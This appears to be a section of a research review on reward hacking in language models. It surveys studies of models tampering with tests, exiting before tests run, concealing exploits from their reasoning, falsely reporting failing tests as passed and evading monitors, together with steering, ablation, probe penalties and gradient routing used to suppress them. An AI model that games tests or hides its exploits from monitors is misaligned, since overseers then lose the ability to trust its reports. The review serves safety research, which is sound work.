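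Jose and Stastny think that pretraining had already linked hacking with misalignment, and that the documents failed to break the link or even strengthened it. To check that such documents can affect later training at all, they trained a model on documents that described reward hackers as preferring consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their results. The model gave more consequentialist answers once it had learned to hack, while training on hacking alone had no such effect. Adding an association therefore seems easier than removing one.

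The result is some evidence against the idea that the boundary disappears once a model sees hacking as permitted. The idea could still hold if the model only talked as if it approved of hacking while its internal judgement stayed the same. That may well be true, but then we would have to measure a model's activations to show that it had come to see hacking as permitted.

### Knowing that a hack is a hack

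Models' written reasoning about their own hacks changes a great deal during training. Beigi and colleagues tracked the model's reasoning about their fixed set of hacks. The share of this reasoning that treated the hack as a correct solution fell from 82% at step 40 to 53% at step 80 and 14% at step 200, while the share that acknowledged a wrong output rose from 11% to 34% and then 74%. At step 140, the model wrote that using an object that always compares equal was "not solving the problem", but that the tests would accept it.

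Hacking became more common as the model got better at recognising hacks, which suggests that recognition didn't hold it back. In its reasoning, the model mostly recognises that the code doesn't solve the task. That knowledge is useful for hacking and needn't involve disapproval.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of disapproval more directly in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained four open models on hard programming problems whose tests had known weaknesses. The prompt described the exploits and then encouraged hacking, forbade it or added no comment. All four models learned to hack under every version of the prompt, though forbidding hacking delayed it and modestly reduced it.

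The prompt had a much larger effect on whether the models admitted what they were doing. Hu and colleagues had another model read the reasoning that came before each hack. The table shows how often the reasoning openly described the exploit.

| What the training prompt added | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Please hack | 98% | 99% | 91% | 99% |
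| Passing is the only goal | 99% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| No comment | 2% | 98% | 20% | 100% |
| Do not hack | 1% | 0% | 4% | 89% |
| Only dangerously misaligned AIs hack like this | 1% | 2% | 59% | 90% |

When the instructions forbade the exploits, both Qwen models almost entirely stopped admitting to them. The reward depended on passing the tests and on the format of the reasoning, so it didn't favour hiding the exploits. The models may have learned to make their reasoning fit the instructions while writing code to pass the tests.

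The models behaved differently, which makes it hard to interpret the concealment as guilt. Gemma usually described the exploit openly even when the prompt condemned it. Llama was far more open after the strong condemnation than after the plain instruction not to hack, the opposite of what one would expect if a sense of wrongdoing drove the concealment.

Hu and colleagues also checked whether Qwen2.5-Coder-7B could still identify the exploits after training with the strongest condemnation. It still labeled them as reward hacks in multiple-choice questions and generally gave sensible answers about someone else's submission. But when asked whether its own solution could begin with `os._exit(0)`, which ends the program before the tests can fail, it more often called this a legitimate safeguard against reward hacking. The untrained model also did this to some extent, and training strengthened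 the tendency.

The code in the two questions was the same, so the label depends partly on whose code it is. A model could therefore have a good internal signal for "reward hack" in general and fail to apply it to its own work. This result comes from one small model, with only 24 answers to each version of the question, so it is worth checking in a larger one.

### When the task is going badly

Some internal states affect hacking without representing it as right or wrong. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues had models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, with no hacking and no emotional words, and used the two kinds of story to define a direction in the models' activations. On impossible software problems, Qwen3.6-27B's activations moved along this direction in the ten turns before it tampered with a test, then moved back afterwards. In runs without cheating, they moved only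 slightly along it over the same turns.

Steering the model showed that the state can affect its behaviour. On one problem, the model cheated in 97% of unsteered runs. Steering it moderately away from "going badly" cut this to 39%, and steering twice as strongly cut it to zero. On another problem, steering toward "going badly" raised cheating from 41% to 87%. Anthropic had earlier found that steering toward desperation increased hacking, but in Qwen, steering against desperation reduced cheating less than steering against "going badly".

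The moderate push seems to have made the model more persistent. It still recognised that the tests were impossible, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer, often until it ran out of submissions. When it did cheat, it edited the test and gave the same sort of excuse, such as a typo in the test. Its view of cheating doesn't appear to have changed, and with more submissions it might have cheated eventually. The largest push worked because the model repeatedly reported, in 13 of 20 runs, that failing tests had passed.

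These pushes were also far larger than any natural change. The rise before a hack was only about a tenth the size of the moderate push, and 73% of the runs without cheating reached the level at which other runs cheated. In GPT-OSS-20B, levels were similarly high in runs that ended in a hack and runs that failed honestly. The state seems to be one influence on whether the model cheats, at least in Qwen, rather than the signal for the choice itself.

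### Does the judgement do anything?

Before a model has been rewarded much for hacking, rules seem to restrain it. When Meek and colleagues added a list of integrity principles to Qwen3.5-27B's prompt, hacking fell from 27% to 2%. They then added a sentence, supposedly from the task's owner, exempting the model from any rule that prevented it from passing the tests. This undid most of the improvement. The model may have represented hacking as wrong and then as permitted, or it may just have followed the latest instruction.

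Hu and colleagues' results suggest that such restraint doesn't last through much training on flawed tests. By the end of training, the models hacked whether the prompt condemned hacking or asked for it. If they still represented the forbidden hacks as wrong, this had little effect on their behavior.

Some hacks may involve no such judgement. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tested Gemma-4-31B on a business task, it often opened a competitor's file after its own work had been rejected once or not at all. The instructions didn't make clear whether this was allowed, and the model's reasoning gave no clear sign that it regarded the file as off limits.

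The signals that detectors pick up also seem to be present whether or not a shortcut is permitted. Jiang and colleagues' probe was trained mostly on invited shortcuts and still recognised uninvited ones. If hacks differed from honest solutions mainly in a sense of wrongdoing, a probe trained on permitted shortcuts should have had little to learn from. However, the probe may have relied on the code itself, so a weaker signal of wrongdoing could exist alongside whatever it detected.

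On this evidence, a representation of wrongdoing is more likely to accompany hacking than to be necessary for it. The representation may inhibit hacking in models that have had little reward for it, and may influence what else a model learns from hacking. No experiment here isolates the representation well enough to be sure of its role.

Researchers could test whether a model that rarely hacks is restrained by a judgement that hacking is wrong. They could find a direction in its activations that separates everyday acts differing only in permission, such as borrowing a neighbour's ladder with and without asking, and then ablate that direction. If forbidden hacks became as common as permitted ones, and the model's honest coding did not get worse, the judgement would be helping the model decide whether to hack. If the model only became more candid about the few hacks it wrote, the judgement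 would affect how it describes hacking but not whether it hacks.

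## What happens to honest skill when hacking is suppressed

If a model stops hacking and still solves problems as well as before, hacking and honest problem solving are at least partly separable. Most researchers who suppress hacking are trying to improve the model's behavior rather than test its mechanisms, so they tend to report honest skill only to check that it hasn't fallen. Their results can still help test for separate mechanisms if we also check what the model does instead of hacking. A model should attempt the task honestly if suppression flipped the signal that chooses between hacking and honest work, but it may keep trying to hack and fail if it only lost the ability to hack. The rate of successful hacks could drop to zero in both cases.

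### Ablating three abilities at once

Beigi and colleagues came closest to running the ablation test for separate mechanisms. They already had directions in Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct's activations for judging correctness, predicting the tests and reasoning about exploits. They removed all three together, each at the layer where it had worked best and at a strength chosen on a separate set of problems.

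Removing the three directions reduced hacking by 26 percentage points. Removing random directions, directions fitted to scrambled labels, or a direction for coding success had less effect. With no flawed evaluator involved, removing the three directions lowered coding accuracy only from 0.61 to 0.59, while removing the coding-success direction lowered it to 0.44.

These numbers satisfy the cross-over condition for a double dissociation. The model without the three directions codes better and hacks less than the model without the coding-success direction, which is hard to explain if both ablations simply damage the same skill by different amounts. The dissociation is far from complete, though. If the model was hacking at its final rate of about 65% before the ablation, more than half of the hacks would have survived. The three directions would then have a necessity of 26/65 = 0.40 for hacking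 and 1 − 0.59/0.61 = 0.03 for ordinary coding.

The ablation also led to fewer narrow-honest programs and more ordinary failures, which score below 0.8 on the flawed tests. So it removed some real but incomplete attempts at the task along with the hacking.

This side effect is better evidence about mechanisms than the 26-point drop. If the ablation had flipped a choice signal, the model would have replaced its hacks with honest attempts. Many would have failed, since these are competition problems, but many would also have been partly correct, so narrow-honest programs should have become more common. The side effect doesn't fit well with dedicated hacking machinery either, because removing that machinery should not have changed how common narrow-honest programs were.

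The pattern looks more like what happened when the toy model with two code-writers lost its test predictor, which mostly hurt hacking but also prevented some honest solutions. The three directions in Beigi and colleagues' model may carry a general skill of fitting code to whatever the tests are likely to accept. The model would need this skill to write always-equal objects, would benefit from it when writing partly correct programs, and would hardly use it when coding without the flawed evaluator. Beigi and colleagues interpret the result similarly, as evidence about behaviour that depends on the evaluator, and they don't recommend the ablation as a fix.

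Hacking and honest problem solving may be more separate than the ablation suggests. The narrow-honest label depends only on test scores, so it could include programs that solve a few cases and special-case the rest. If the ablation mainly removed those programs, it was more selective than it looks. Checking this would require reading the programs.

### Steering and activation capping

Meek and colleagues suppressed hacking in Qwen3.5-27B by changing its activations at layer 35 on every token of its reasoning. They compared three operations along a direction v of length 1. With p = v·h as the activation's position along that direction, these are

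$$\text{addition:}\quad h' = h + s\,v$$

$$\text{cap:}\quad h' = h - \max(0,\; p - \tau)\,v$$

$$\text{floor:}\quad h' = h + \max(0,\; \tau - p)\,v$$

Suppose that v is (1, 0) and points towards hacking, and that two tokens have activations (3, 2) and (1, 2). Addition with s = −2 turns them into (1, 2) and (−1, 2). Capping the original activations at τ = 2 turns the first into (2, 2) and leaves the second unchanged. Activation capping is appealing because it changes only the tokens that go too far towards hacking. A floor instead raises values that are too low. Meek and colleagues used a floor with a direction for reasoning that cites a list of integrity principles.

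Each setting was tested on 30 ImpossibleBench problems and on the original versions with correct tests, with two attempts at each. Without steering, the model hacked in 27% of attempts at the impossible versions and solved the originals in 75% of attempts. Setting a cap of −8 on the direction that distinguishes hacking from declining cut hacking to 3%, and adding −6 along the same direction eliminated it. In both cases, the model solved the originals in 77% of attempts.

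The best result came from a vector found by optimisation rather than by averaging activations. The researchers took 108 sentences in which the model committed to a hack. They used gradient descent to adjust the vector so that it made those sentences less likely and sentences such as "I should not cheat here" more likely. Adding this vector at strength 16 brought hacking to 0% and solving to 82%.

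The rise from 75% to 82% is a difference of only four solutions in 60 attempts, which is too small to show that steering made the model a better programmer. A real loss of ten points could also easily go unnoticed in any one setting. Pooling the settings gives slightly better evidence. Across the seven settings of the hacking-versus-declining direction that left hacking at 3% or less, the model solved 73% on average, so a large loss of skill is unlikely. However, the effect on skill depends on the method. Capping at −8 along a separately optimised vector cut hacking to 2% but also lowered solving to 63%.

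Stronger steering can damage answers outside coding. On the non-coding prompts from School of Reward Hacks, the strongest optimised vector cut hacked answers from 42% to 6% but raised degenerate answers from 4% to 11%.

The behavior that replaced hacking depended on the steering setting. Without steering, the model submitted an honest but failing solution to the impossible problems in 60% of attempts. Adding −4 along the hacking-versus-declining direction raised this to 88% and cut hacking to 2%, with honest submissions rising by more than hacking fell. With the cap at −8, hacking fell by 24 percentage points but honest submissions rose by only 12. The share of attempts that ended in neither, which includes runs where the model never submitted anything, rose from 13% to 25%.

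The first of these outcomes is what we would expect from flipping a choice signal, unlike the extra failures in Beigi and colleagues' ablation. But a model can make an honest submission on an impossible problem by stopping without a solution. Meek and colleagues note that pushing away from hacking along this direction also pushes the model towards finishing its work, so some of the effect may come from giving up sooner.

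Capping is also a limited test of whether hacking and honest problem solving use separate mechanisms. If honest reasoning rarely reaches the cap's threshold, capping will leave honest skill intact no matter how many mechanisms the two share.

The clearest reason for caution is that the prompt with integrity principles did as well as steering, cutting hacking to 2% with 77% of the original problems solved and 78% honest submissions on the impossible ones. That doesn't prove the prompt removed a hacking circuit. Steering doesn't change the weights either, so the model can hack again as soon as the researchers turn it off. Both results are good evidence that Qwen3.5-27B can code well without hacking, but neither provides much evidence about which mechanisms it uses when it does hack.

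### Penalties based on a shortcut score

Training changes the weights, so in principle it could get rid of hacking machinery instead of just bypassing it. Wu and Tang tried this by scoring each of a model's 16 attempts at a problem along their shortcut direction. They converted the scores to z, the number of standard deviations above the group's average, and reduced the reward r of attempts with above-average scores in one of two ways:

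$$\text{additive:}\quad r' = r - \alpha\max(z, 0)$$

$$\text{multiplicative:}\quad r' = r\,\bigl(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr)\ \text{ if } z > 0$$

Here α sets the strength of the penalty, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which lies between 0.5 and 1 when z is positive. The paper describes the score as coming from the last token of the prompt, but that token's activation would be identical for all 16 attempts, so the score could not distinguish between them. The score presumably comes from the end of each response instead.

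How well the penalty deters hacking depends heavily on its strength. For a successful hack with z = 1, σ(z) is 0.73. The multiplicative penalty with α = 1 leaves the hack with a reward of 3.5 × 0.27 = 0.94, still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure that compiles. With α = 2, the hack gets −1.62. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini-instruct's hacking rate dropped from 84.0% to 24.9% when Wu and Tang raised α from 1 to 2. The additive penalty with α = 2 leaves the same hack with a reward of 1.5, and Phi still hacked in 64.8% of cases.

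Relative scoring may also explain why a quarter of Phi's responses remained hacks. If all 16 attempts are hacks, roughly half score below the group's average and keep their full reward.

Honest skill appeared to recover when training included the multiplicative penalty. Wu and Tang trained models with access to the test function, then withdrew that access and tested them on LeetCode problems. Phi solved 1.2% of the problems after ordinary training and 12.0% after training with the penalty, compared with 15.2% for a copy that had never had access. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved 1.9% and 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for a copy that had never had access.

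However, Phi could still program when its solve rate was 1.2%. It solved 57.3% of HumanEval, another set of programming problems, compared with 68.2% for the copy that never had access. Much of the rise to 12.0% may therefore come from the model trying to solve the problems again, rather than from skill that the penalty protected.

Wu and Tang's more useful control applied the penalty where the models had no access to the tests and so nothing to hack. Phi's solve rate was 15.0% with the multiplicative penalty and 15.2% without it, and Llama's was 6.8% either way. Solve rates held up better than one would expect from the formula. With α = 2, any attempt with an above-average shortcut score loses all its reward, even if it is correct, and in a group of honest attempts that would be about half of them. But correct solutions could still earn more than failures on average, as long as they didn't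 tend to have higher shortcut scores.

The shortcut direction and coding skill seem largely distinct, at least in these two small models. If correct solutions had scored high along the direction, the penalty would have trained the skill away. Phi did worse with the additive penalty, solving 12.7% of problems, though Wu and Tang attribute such differences to sampling.

They also tried suppressing the shortcut direction by removing any positive component along it while the model generated its attempts during training. Phi still ended up hacking in 72.3% of cases and Llama in 53.4%. Training can only reinforce hacks that a model produces, so both models must have hacked while the direction was blocked. The shortcut direction is therefore not necessary for hacking, although it is a good sign of it.

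### Penalties based on a probe

Jiang and colleagues used their activation probe as a penalty while training Qwen3-8B on problems with read-only tests. An attempt's reward was

$$R - \lambda\psi$$

where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, and ψ is the probe's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the attempt contains a shortcut. After ordinary training, hacks made up 85.1% of the programs that passed, and only 8.3% of all attempts were honest passes. With λ = 10, hacks made up 1.5% of passing programs and honest passes rose to 30.8% of attempts.

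The improvement held under a stricter check that counted only honest programs that also passed the hidden tests. These made up 16% to 17% of attempts in the runs with a strong penalty, compared with 3% to 6% without one. Another 9% to 12% of attempts in the strong-penalty runs passed the visible tests honestly but failed hidden ones. The penalty therefore left many narrow solutions in place, whereas Beigi and colleagues' ablation suppressed them. This is probably because Jiang and colleagues' judge had labelled such programs as honest, so the probe learned not to flag them.

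Again, the penalty preserved skill more than it created it. Before any of this training, Qwen3-8B passed honestly in 24.3% of attempts on the wider set of read-only problems. The problems aren't the same, but the comparison suggests that ordinary training on the visible tests displaced honest solutions and that the penalty mostly prevented this.

Jiang and colleagues also found a penalty that nearly eliminated honest passes. It used a different probe, which reads the model's activations after a question about whether it responded truthfully. Late in training with λ = 10, this penalty subtracted an average of 1.99 from the reward for honest passing programs, more than the 1 they earned for passing. The model learned to leave the solution file empty. Across ten runs, the share of attempts with an empty file rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360, while honest passes fell from 18% to 2%.

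This collapse probably happened because the probe identified hacking inaccurately. When Jiang and colleagues refitted the same kind of probe on more complete labels, honest passes stayed at 26.2% in late training. Since detector errors can cause a loss of honest skill, such a loss doesn't by itself show that hacking and honest solving share mechanisms inside the model.

A penalty can also work without any information from inside the model. Jiang and colleagues trained the model with a penalty based on 22 features of the finished files. Between steps 140 and 240, hacks were 1.2% of passing programs and honest passes were 33.3% of attempts. The corresponding figures for the best activation probe were 0.5% and 24.5%. If training with a detector that doesn't use activations can separate hacking from honest work, the separation doesn't depend on a boundary that was already visible inside the model.

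### Perfect and imperfect monitors

*Steering RL Training* (ariaw, Engels and Nanda, 2025) is the broadest comparison of training methods. It used Qwen3-4B and nearly the same `run_tests()` loophole as Wu and Tang. Without any intervention, the trained model hacked in 79% of cases. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but also overwrote the test function.

The researchers compared two ways of using a monitor that flags hacks. A penalty subtracts 3 from a flagged attempt's reward, cancelling what it gained by passing. Screening drops flagged attempts from the training update. They first used a perfect monitor, which checked every program against the real tests. Hacking was about zero with the penalty and 0.9% with screening. Both of the resulting models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. This surprised the researchers, who don't have a firm explanation.

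The 0.9% is informative because hacking increased slightly even though screening had removed every hack from the updates. Attempts to overwrite the tests also became more common, because a correct solution that overwrote them was not flagged and kept its reward. Rewarding overwriting in correct solutions apparently also made the model more likely to use it to pass with incorrect ones. This is what one would expect if the model uses the same habit in both cases, and an attempt is labeled a hack only when its honest code fails.

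Honest skill was lower when the monitor was less accurate. The researchers randomly flipped some of the perfect monitor's labels, and also tried a probe and a language-model judge as monitors. Across runs, the monitor's accuracy correlated with final coding performance at 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties. False alarms penalize or discard honest solutions, so part of any measured loss of skill under suppression comes from the monitor's errors.

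Missed hacks cause the opposite problem. Suppose that the monitor catches 90% of hacks. A caught hack keeps only the 0.5 for correct formatting, while a missed one earns 3.5, so the average is

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest failure earns 0.5, so the model still gains by hacking. In one of the runs with a 90% accurate monitor, it ended up doing so. The probe was only 80% accurate during training, but its penalty stopped hacking in every run. ariaw and colleagues suggest that the probe may detect precursors of hacking. Another possible explanation is that the probe's errors were mostly false alarms, whereas randomly flipped labels are bound to let some hacks through.

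They also tested inoculation prompting, which reduced hacking only partly, with large differences between runs. The prompt that protected best against hacking also lowered coding performance the most.

### Hacking and honest skill before and after

The table collects the main results. For ablation, steering and prompting, "before" means the same model without the intervention. For training methods, it means a copy trained on the same flawed reward without the intervention. Studies measure hacking and honest skill differently, so the rows are not directly comparable.

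| Study and model | Intervention | Hacking | Honest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beigi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Ablate three directions | Down 26 points | Coding accuracy 61% → 59% |
| Same | Ablate coding-success direction | Smaller effect | Coding accuracy 61% → 44% |
| Meek and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B | Cap at −8 | 27% → 3% | Problems solved 75% → 77% |
| Same | Add optimised vector | 27% → 0% | Problems solved 75% → 82% |
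| Same | Integrity prompt | 27% → 2% | Problems solved 75% → 77% |
| Wu and Tang, Phi-4-mini | Block direction in training | 99.9% → 72.3% | LeetCode solved 1.2% → 6.1% |
| Same | Multiplicative penalty | 99.9% → 24.9% | LeetCode solved 1.2% → 12.0% |
| Same, no hacking possible in training | Multiplicative penalty | 2.5% → 2.7% | LeetCode solved 15.2% → 15.0% |
| Wu and Tang, Llama-3.2-3B | Multiplicative penalty | 78.9% → 15.1% | LeetCode solved 1.9% → 5.1% |
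| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Probe penalty, λ = 10 | 85.1% → 1.5% of passes | Honest passes 8.3% → 30.8% of attempts |
| ariaw and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Penalty, perfect monitor | 79% → about 0% | Better than training without the loophole |

Honest performance rarely falls when hacking is suppressed, and in the training experiments it rises. This is strong evidence against the idea that a model has to hack in order to code well. But the rise happens mainly because hacks and honest solutions compete for reward, which they would do whether or not the same components produce both. Of the interventions here, only the ablation by Beigi and colleagues removed specific abilities and then checked several kinds of program for damage, and it was also the only one to find an overlap.

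### Finding a boundary and creating one

Gradient routing takes a more direct approach. It confines a behaviour to chosen weights during training, so that researchers can delete those weights afterwards. Normally, every training example can change every trainable weight. Gradient routing multiplies each change by a mask:

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\sum_i m_{ij}\, g_{ij}$$

Here g_ij is the gradient that example i contributes for weight θ_j, η is the step size, and the mask m_ij is 1 if the example may change that weight and 0 if not. If a monitor flags two of eight attempts as hacks, the mask could let those two change only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. The adapter would learn to hack, and removing it should remove the hacking.

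*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies this to reward hacking with a method called GRAFT. In its test environments, a monitor could detect some hacks but not others. Penalties and filtering mostly eliminated the detectable hacks but left high rates of undetectable ones. With GRAFT, the model still learned to hack during training but did not learn to avoid the monitor, presumably because it was not penalized when caught. After the researchers removed GRAFT's adapter, the model hacked less than with any other method they tested, and it was still better at the intended tasks than before training.

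The training procedure imposed this separation of hacking from honest skill, which appears to be the cleanest so far. The result therefore doesn't show whether the two are separate in a model trained normally. A version of GRAFT with the adapter but without routing learned both kinds of hack, so adding spare weights was not enough.

The result shows that what training adds to make a model hack can be separate from what it adds to make the model better at the task. The finding is limited, though, because the adapter works on top of a model that can already read problems and write code, and hacking and honest solving presumably both use those skills. The adapter might only need to contain a signal for choosing between them.

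Some evidence suggests that routing follows a boundary the model already has. The representation that GRAFT's adapter learned sometimes generalised to other hacks in other environments, which would be unlikely if routing had only learned an arbitrary division of the training data. A LessWrong post, *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, tested routing without labelled hacks. Steering vectors were not precise enough to sort realistic hacks from clean solutions. Using a vector to set an adapter's starting weights worked better, because the adapter then absorbed much of the hacking by itself, and this suppressed about 63% of it. Methods with labelled examples get close to complete suppression, but the 63% may be better evidence about the model's own boundary, because training used no labels to identify hacks.

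As a control, researchers could route an honest but arbitrary category, such as all problems about strings, into an adapter and then remove it. If the model lost only its ability to solve string problems, successful routing would be little evidence about hacking in particular. If string problems proved much harder to confine to an adapter than hacks, that would be some evidence that hacking is naturally separate from honest problem solving.

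### Suppressed hacks and missing ones

A low hacking rate after an intervention doesn't show that a model has lost the ability to hack. Beigi and colleagues' gold-trained copy had nearly stopped hacking but quickly resumed when the flawed tests returned. Unless a suppressed model also fails to finish a hack when given the opening lines, a change in the signal that determines whether the model hacks explains its low hacking rate at least as well as the loss of any mechanism for hacking.

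Sometimes hacking continues but the detector no longer catches it. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a penalty based on the words and word pairs in its files. Hacking fell at first, but between steps 121 and 240 hacks made up 46% of passing programs in training. The model had largely stopped writing comments that named the shortcut, and the word-based detector missed 339 of 344 hacks. An activation probe that was not used in that training caught 96% of them. Monitors also became less accurate in ariaw and colleagues' experiments, losing about 16 points of accuracy over the runs in which hacking broke out. In one of those runs, the model's answers grew longer, which made the judge less reliable.

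Meek and colleagues acknowledge that they intervened along only one direction, though hacking may occupy a larger subspace. Hacks that survive an ablation, as most seem to have done in Beigi and colleagues' experiment, may depend on directions that nobody looked for.

The choice of hack also matters. Even if all harder hacks used the same skills as honest work, a model could lose a simple one, such as printing a success message, with no effect on its honest code. The study by Beigi and colleagues included the harder `conftest.py` hacks, and it is the one in which honest work was somewhat impaired. Three known exploits in one model are too few to establish a pattern. A simple test would be to ablate the same directions separately for easy and difficult hacks.

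Most of these experiments also used Qwen models, and all the models with published results in the table have 27 billion parameters or fewer. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes tests with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. In Qwen 3 models, a propensity to hack tended not to generalise from one coding problem to another. It generalised much more readily in GPT-OSS models after supervised training on hacks. A habit tied to particular problems should be easier to remove without side effects than a general tendency to look for flaws to exploit. The penalties that left honest skill intact in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B might therefore do more damage in GPT-OSS models.

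## Shortcuts and general solutions in traced circuits

Suppressing hacks shows what a model can do without them, but not how it computed them. Even the ablation by Beigi and colleagues did not trace the computation from the problem to the code. A literature search found no published circuit tracing of special-casing or any other way of cheating on coding tests. The closest evidence comes from models that take other shortcuts: tiny networks that memorise sums, a mathematics model that recalls leaked exam answers, a chat model that works backwards from a user's guess, and another that learned to please a biased grader.

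### Memorised sums and general addition

Modular addition wraps round like a clock, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer (a very small relative of a language model) to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping round at 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got those right but did badly on the rest, which suggests it had memorised the answers it was trained on. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

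The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2. The network uses several such clocks at different speeds and gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

Here k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52, and α_k is the weight on clock k. One clock isn't enough to pick out the answer reliably. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high has a cosine of 0.998, barely below the correct answer's 1. With k = 35, the same wrong answer has a cosine of −0.99, so combining the two clocks rules it out.

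When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. The researchers could therefore track the general method and memorisation separately during training. The network's error with only the five frequencies left measures how well the general method works, and its error without them measures how well the rest of the network does, mainly by recalling memorised sums.

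Both measures changed gradually before accuracy jumped. The general circuit formed while the model still stored the memorised sums, and the jump came only as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed those sums.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained networks that both memorised answers and learned a general method for addition. They replaced some of the correct answers in the training data with random numbers, which a network can learn only by memorising them. In one experiment, they trained a network on half of all possible addition problems, with 35% of the answers corrupted. Without weight decay or similar measures, the network learned the wrong answers and still solved nearly all the unseen problems correctly.

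The general method relies on regular waves, so Doshi and colleagues measured how close each neuron's weights were to a single wave:

$$\text{IPR} = \frac{\sum_i |\tilde{u}_i|^4}{\left(\sum_i |\tilde{u}_i|^2\right)^2}$$

Here ũ_i is the strength of wave i in the weights. The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is 1 for one wave and 0.25 for four waves of equal strength. The neurons fell into two groups, one with high IPR and one with low IPR.

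Removing neurons from the low end stopped the network from giving the corrupted answers it had memorized, while its accuracy on correct sums stayed high. Removing neurons from the high end destroyed its ability to add unseen numbers, but it still gave the memorized corrupted answers. This double dissociation is much cleaner than the one in Beigi and colleagues' ablation, and is strong evidence that one network can keep a shortcut and a general solution in separate parts.

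The same network design also shows why good behaviour can be misleading. With enough weight decay, nearly all the memorising neurons became general ones, and the network gave the true sum even where its training data had a false one. Batch normalisation, which rescales the neurons' outputs, also stopped the network from repeating false answers, but it scaled down the memorising neurons without removing them. Similarly, a model that has stopped reward hacking could have lost the mechanism for it or could just be using it less.

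### How clean is the split?

Later work suggests that the split between memorising and general solutions is less clear. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that networks already contain much of the correct algorithm while they are memorising, and that grokking sharpens it. A network that appears only to recall answers may therefore already have a rough version of the general method.

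The size of a circuit also depends on how the network learns. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares learning rules, the procedures that turn errors into weight changes. Some rules produced a wave-based computation in a small group of neurons, while others spread the same computation over nearly the whole network. Random seeds made little difference. The researchers could also spread out a finished circuit without changing the network's accuracy on unseen sums.

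Two models might use the same algorithm for hacking even if ablating a few neurons stops one from hacking and barely affects the other. Failing to find a compact hacking circuit is therefore weak evidence that no separate hacking mechanism exists.

Memorising sums is also a shortcut that is unusually distinct from the general method, because a false answer has nothing in common with the true sum and the general method can't help produce it. Each memorised answer takes up extra capacity, whereas the circuit for adding angles works for every pair of numbers. The general method should therefore become increasingly efficient compared with memorisation as the training set grows. Varma and colleagues (2023), whom Doshi and colleagues cite, investigated the critical amount of data that grokking requires.

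The lookup table for `median` also lists answers, but a model that can see the tests doesn't have to store those answers in its weights. It can copy them from the test file into a Python dictionary. The same procedure works for any function with visible tests, so training on thousands of problems could reinforce a single method of special-casing. The model may then be using a general skill to write a program that looks up answers. The evidence from modular addition for separate mechanisms is therefore strongest for hacks that depend on answers stored in the model's weights.

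### Recalling leaked answers

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, traced a shortcut of this kind in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Reinforcement learning had improved the model's scores on some mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers, probably because its pretraining data included the benchmark questions. When Yan and colleagues gave the model the beginning of a question, it could often complete the question from memory. Reinforcement learning seems to have made it better at retrieving answers it had already memorised.

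They copied activations between the original model and the trained one to find where the retrieval happened, and identified layers 18 to 20 as the trigger. They then restored the original weights in those layers' MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. The results for MATH-500 show a fairly selective effect:

- On leaked questions, accuracy fell from 98% to 86%.
- On questions that the researchers used as examples of ordinary reasoning, it hardly changed.

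The original model already answered 78% of the leaked questions correctly, and training added 20 percentage points. Resetting the three layers removed only 12 of those points, which means much of the shortcut was elsewhere. Later layers also contributed, and the trigger layers did not work well without them. On MinervaMath, another benchmark, a model that kept only the changes in layers 18 to 22 scored 46%, below the original model's 50%.

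In one example, the strength of an early signal may have determined whether the model used a memorised answer. In a run where the model answered a leaked question correctly, layer 19 pushed towards retrieval, and layer 23 then supplied the memorised answer, "4". In a run where it wrongly answered "3", layers 23 to 25 still pushed towards "4", but the layer 19 signal was weaker. This is only one question, and the two runs could differ in other ways.

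Yan and colleagues also tried intervening only when a probe suggested that the model was recalling an answer. The model then got 19 wrong out of 128 questions that it had answered correctly only after training. Accuracy on two newer benchmarks did not change, because the probe never triggered the intervention there. These results are evidence that the probe is selective, but they don't test whether the neurons changed by the intervention also matter for honest reasoning.

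Resetting the layers mainly harms recall, but no matching set of layers matters only for reasoning, so the dissociation is one-sided. The model also wasn't exploiting a flaw in the grader, and some researchers would count a remembered answer as honest. Still, this is the clearest traced shortcut in a language model trained with automatically checked rewards, and it seems partly separate from ordinary reasoning.

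### Working backwards from a hint

Copying an expected value from a test is closer to behavior Anthropic traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced the model's MLP neurons with features that are easier to interpret. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph showing which features contributed to others and to the output. They then checked the graph by changing those features in the original model.

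When Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of 23423, which it can't readily work out, it claimed to have used a calculator and apparently guessed. There was no sign of a real calculation in the graph, though the graph may be incomplete.

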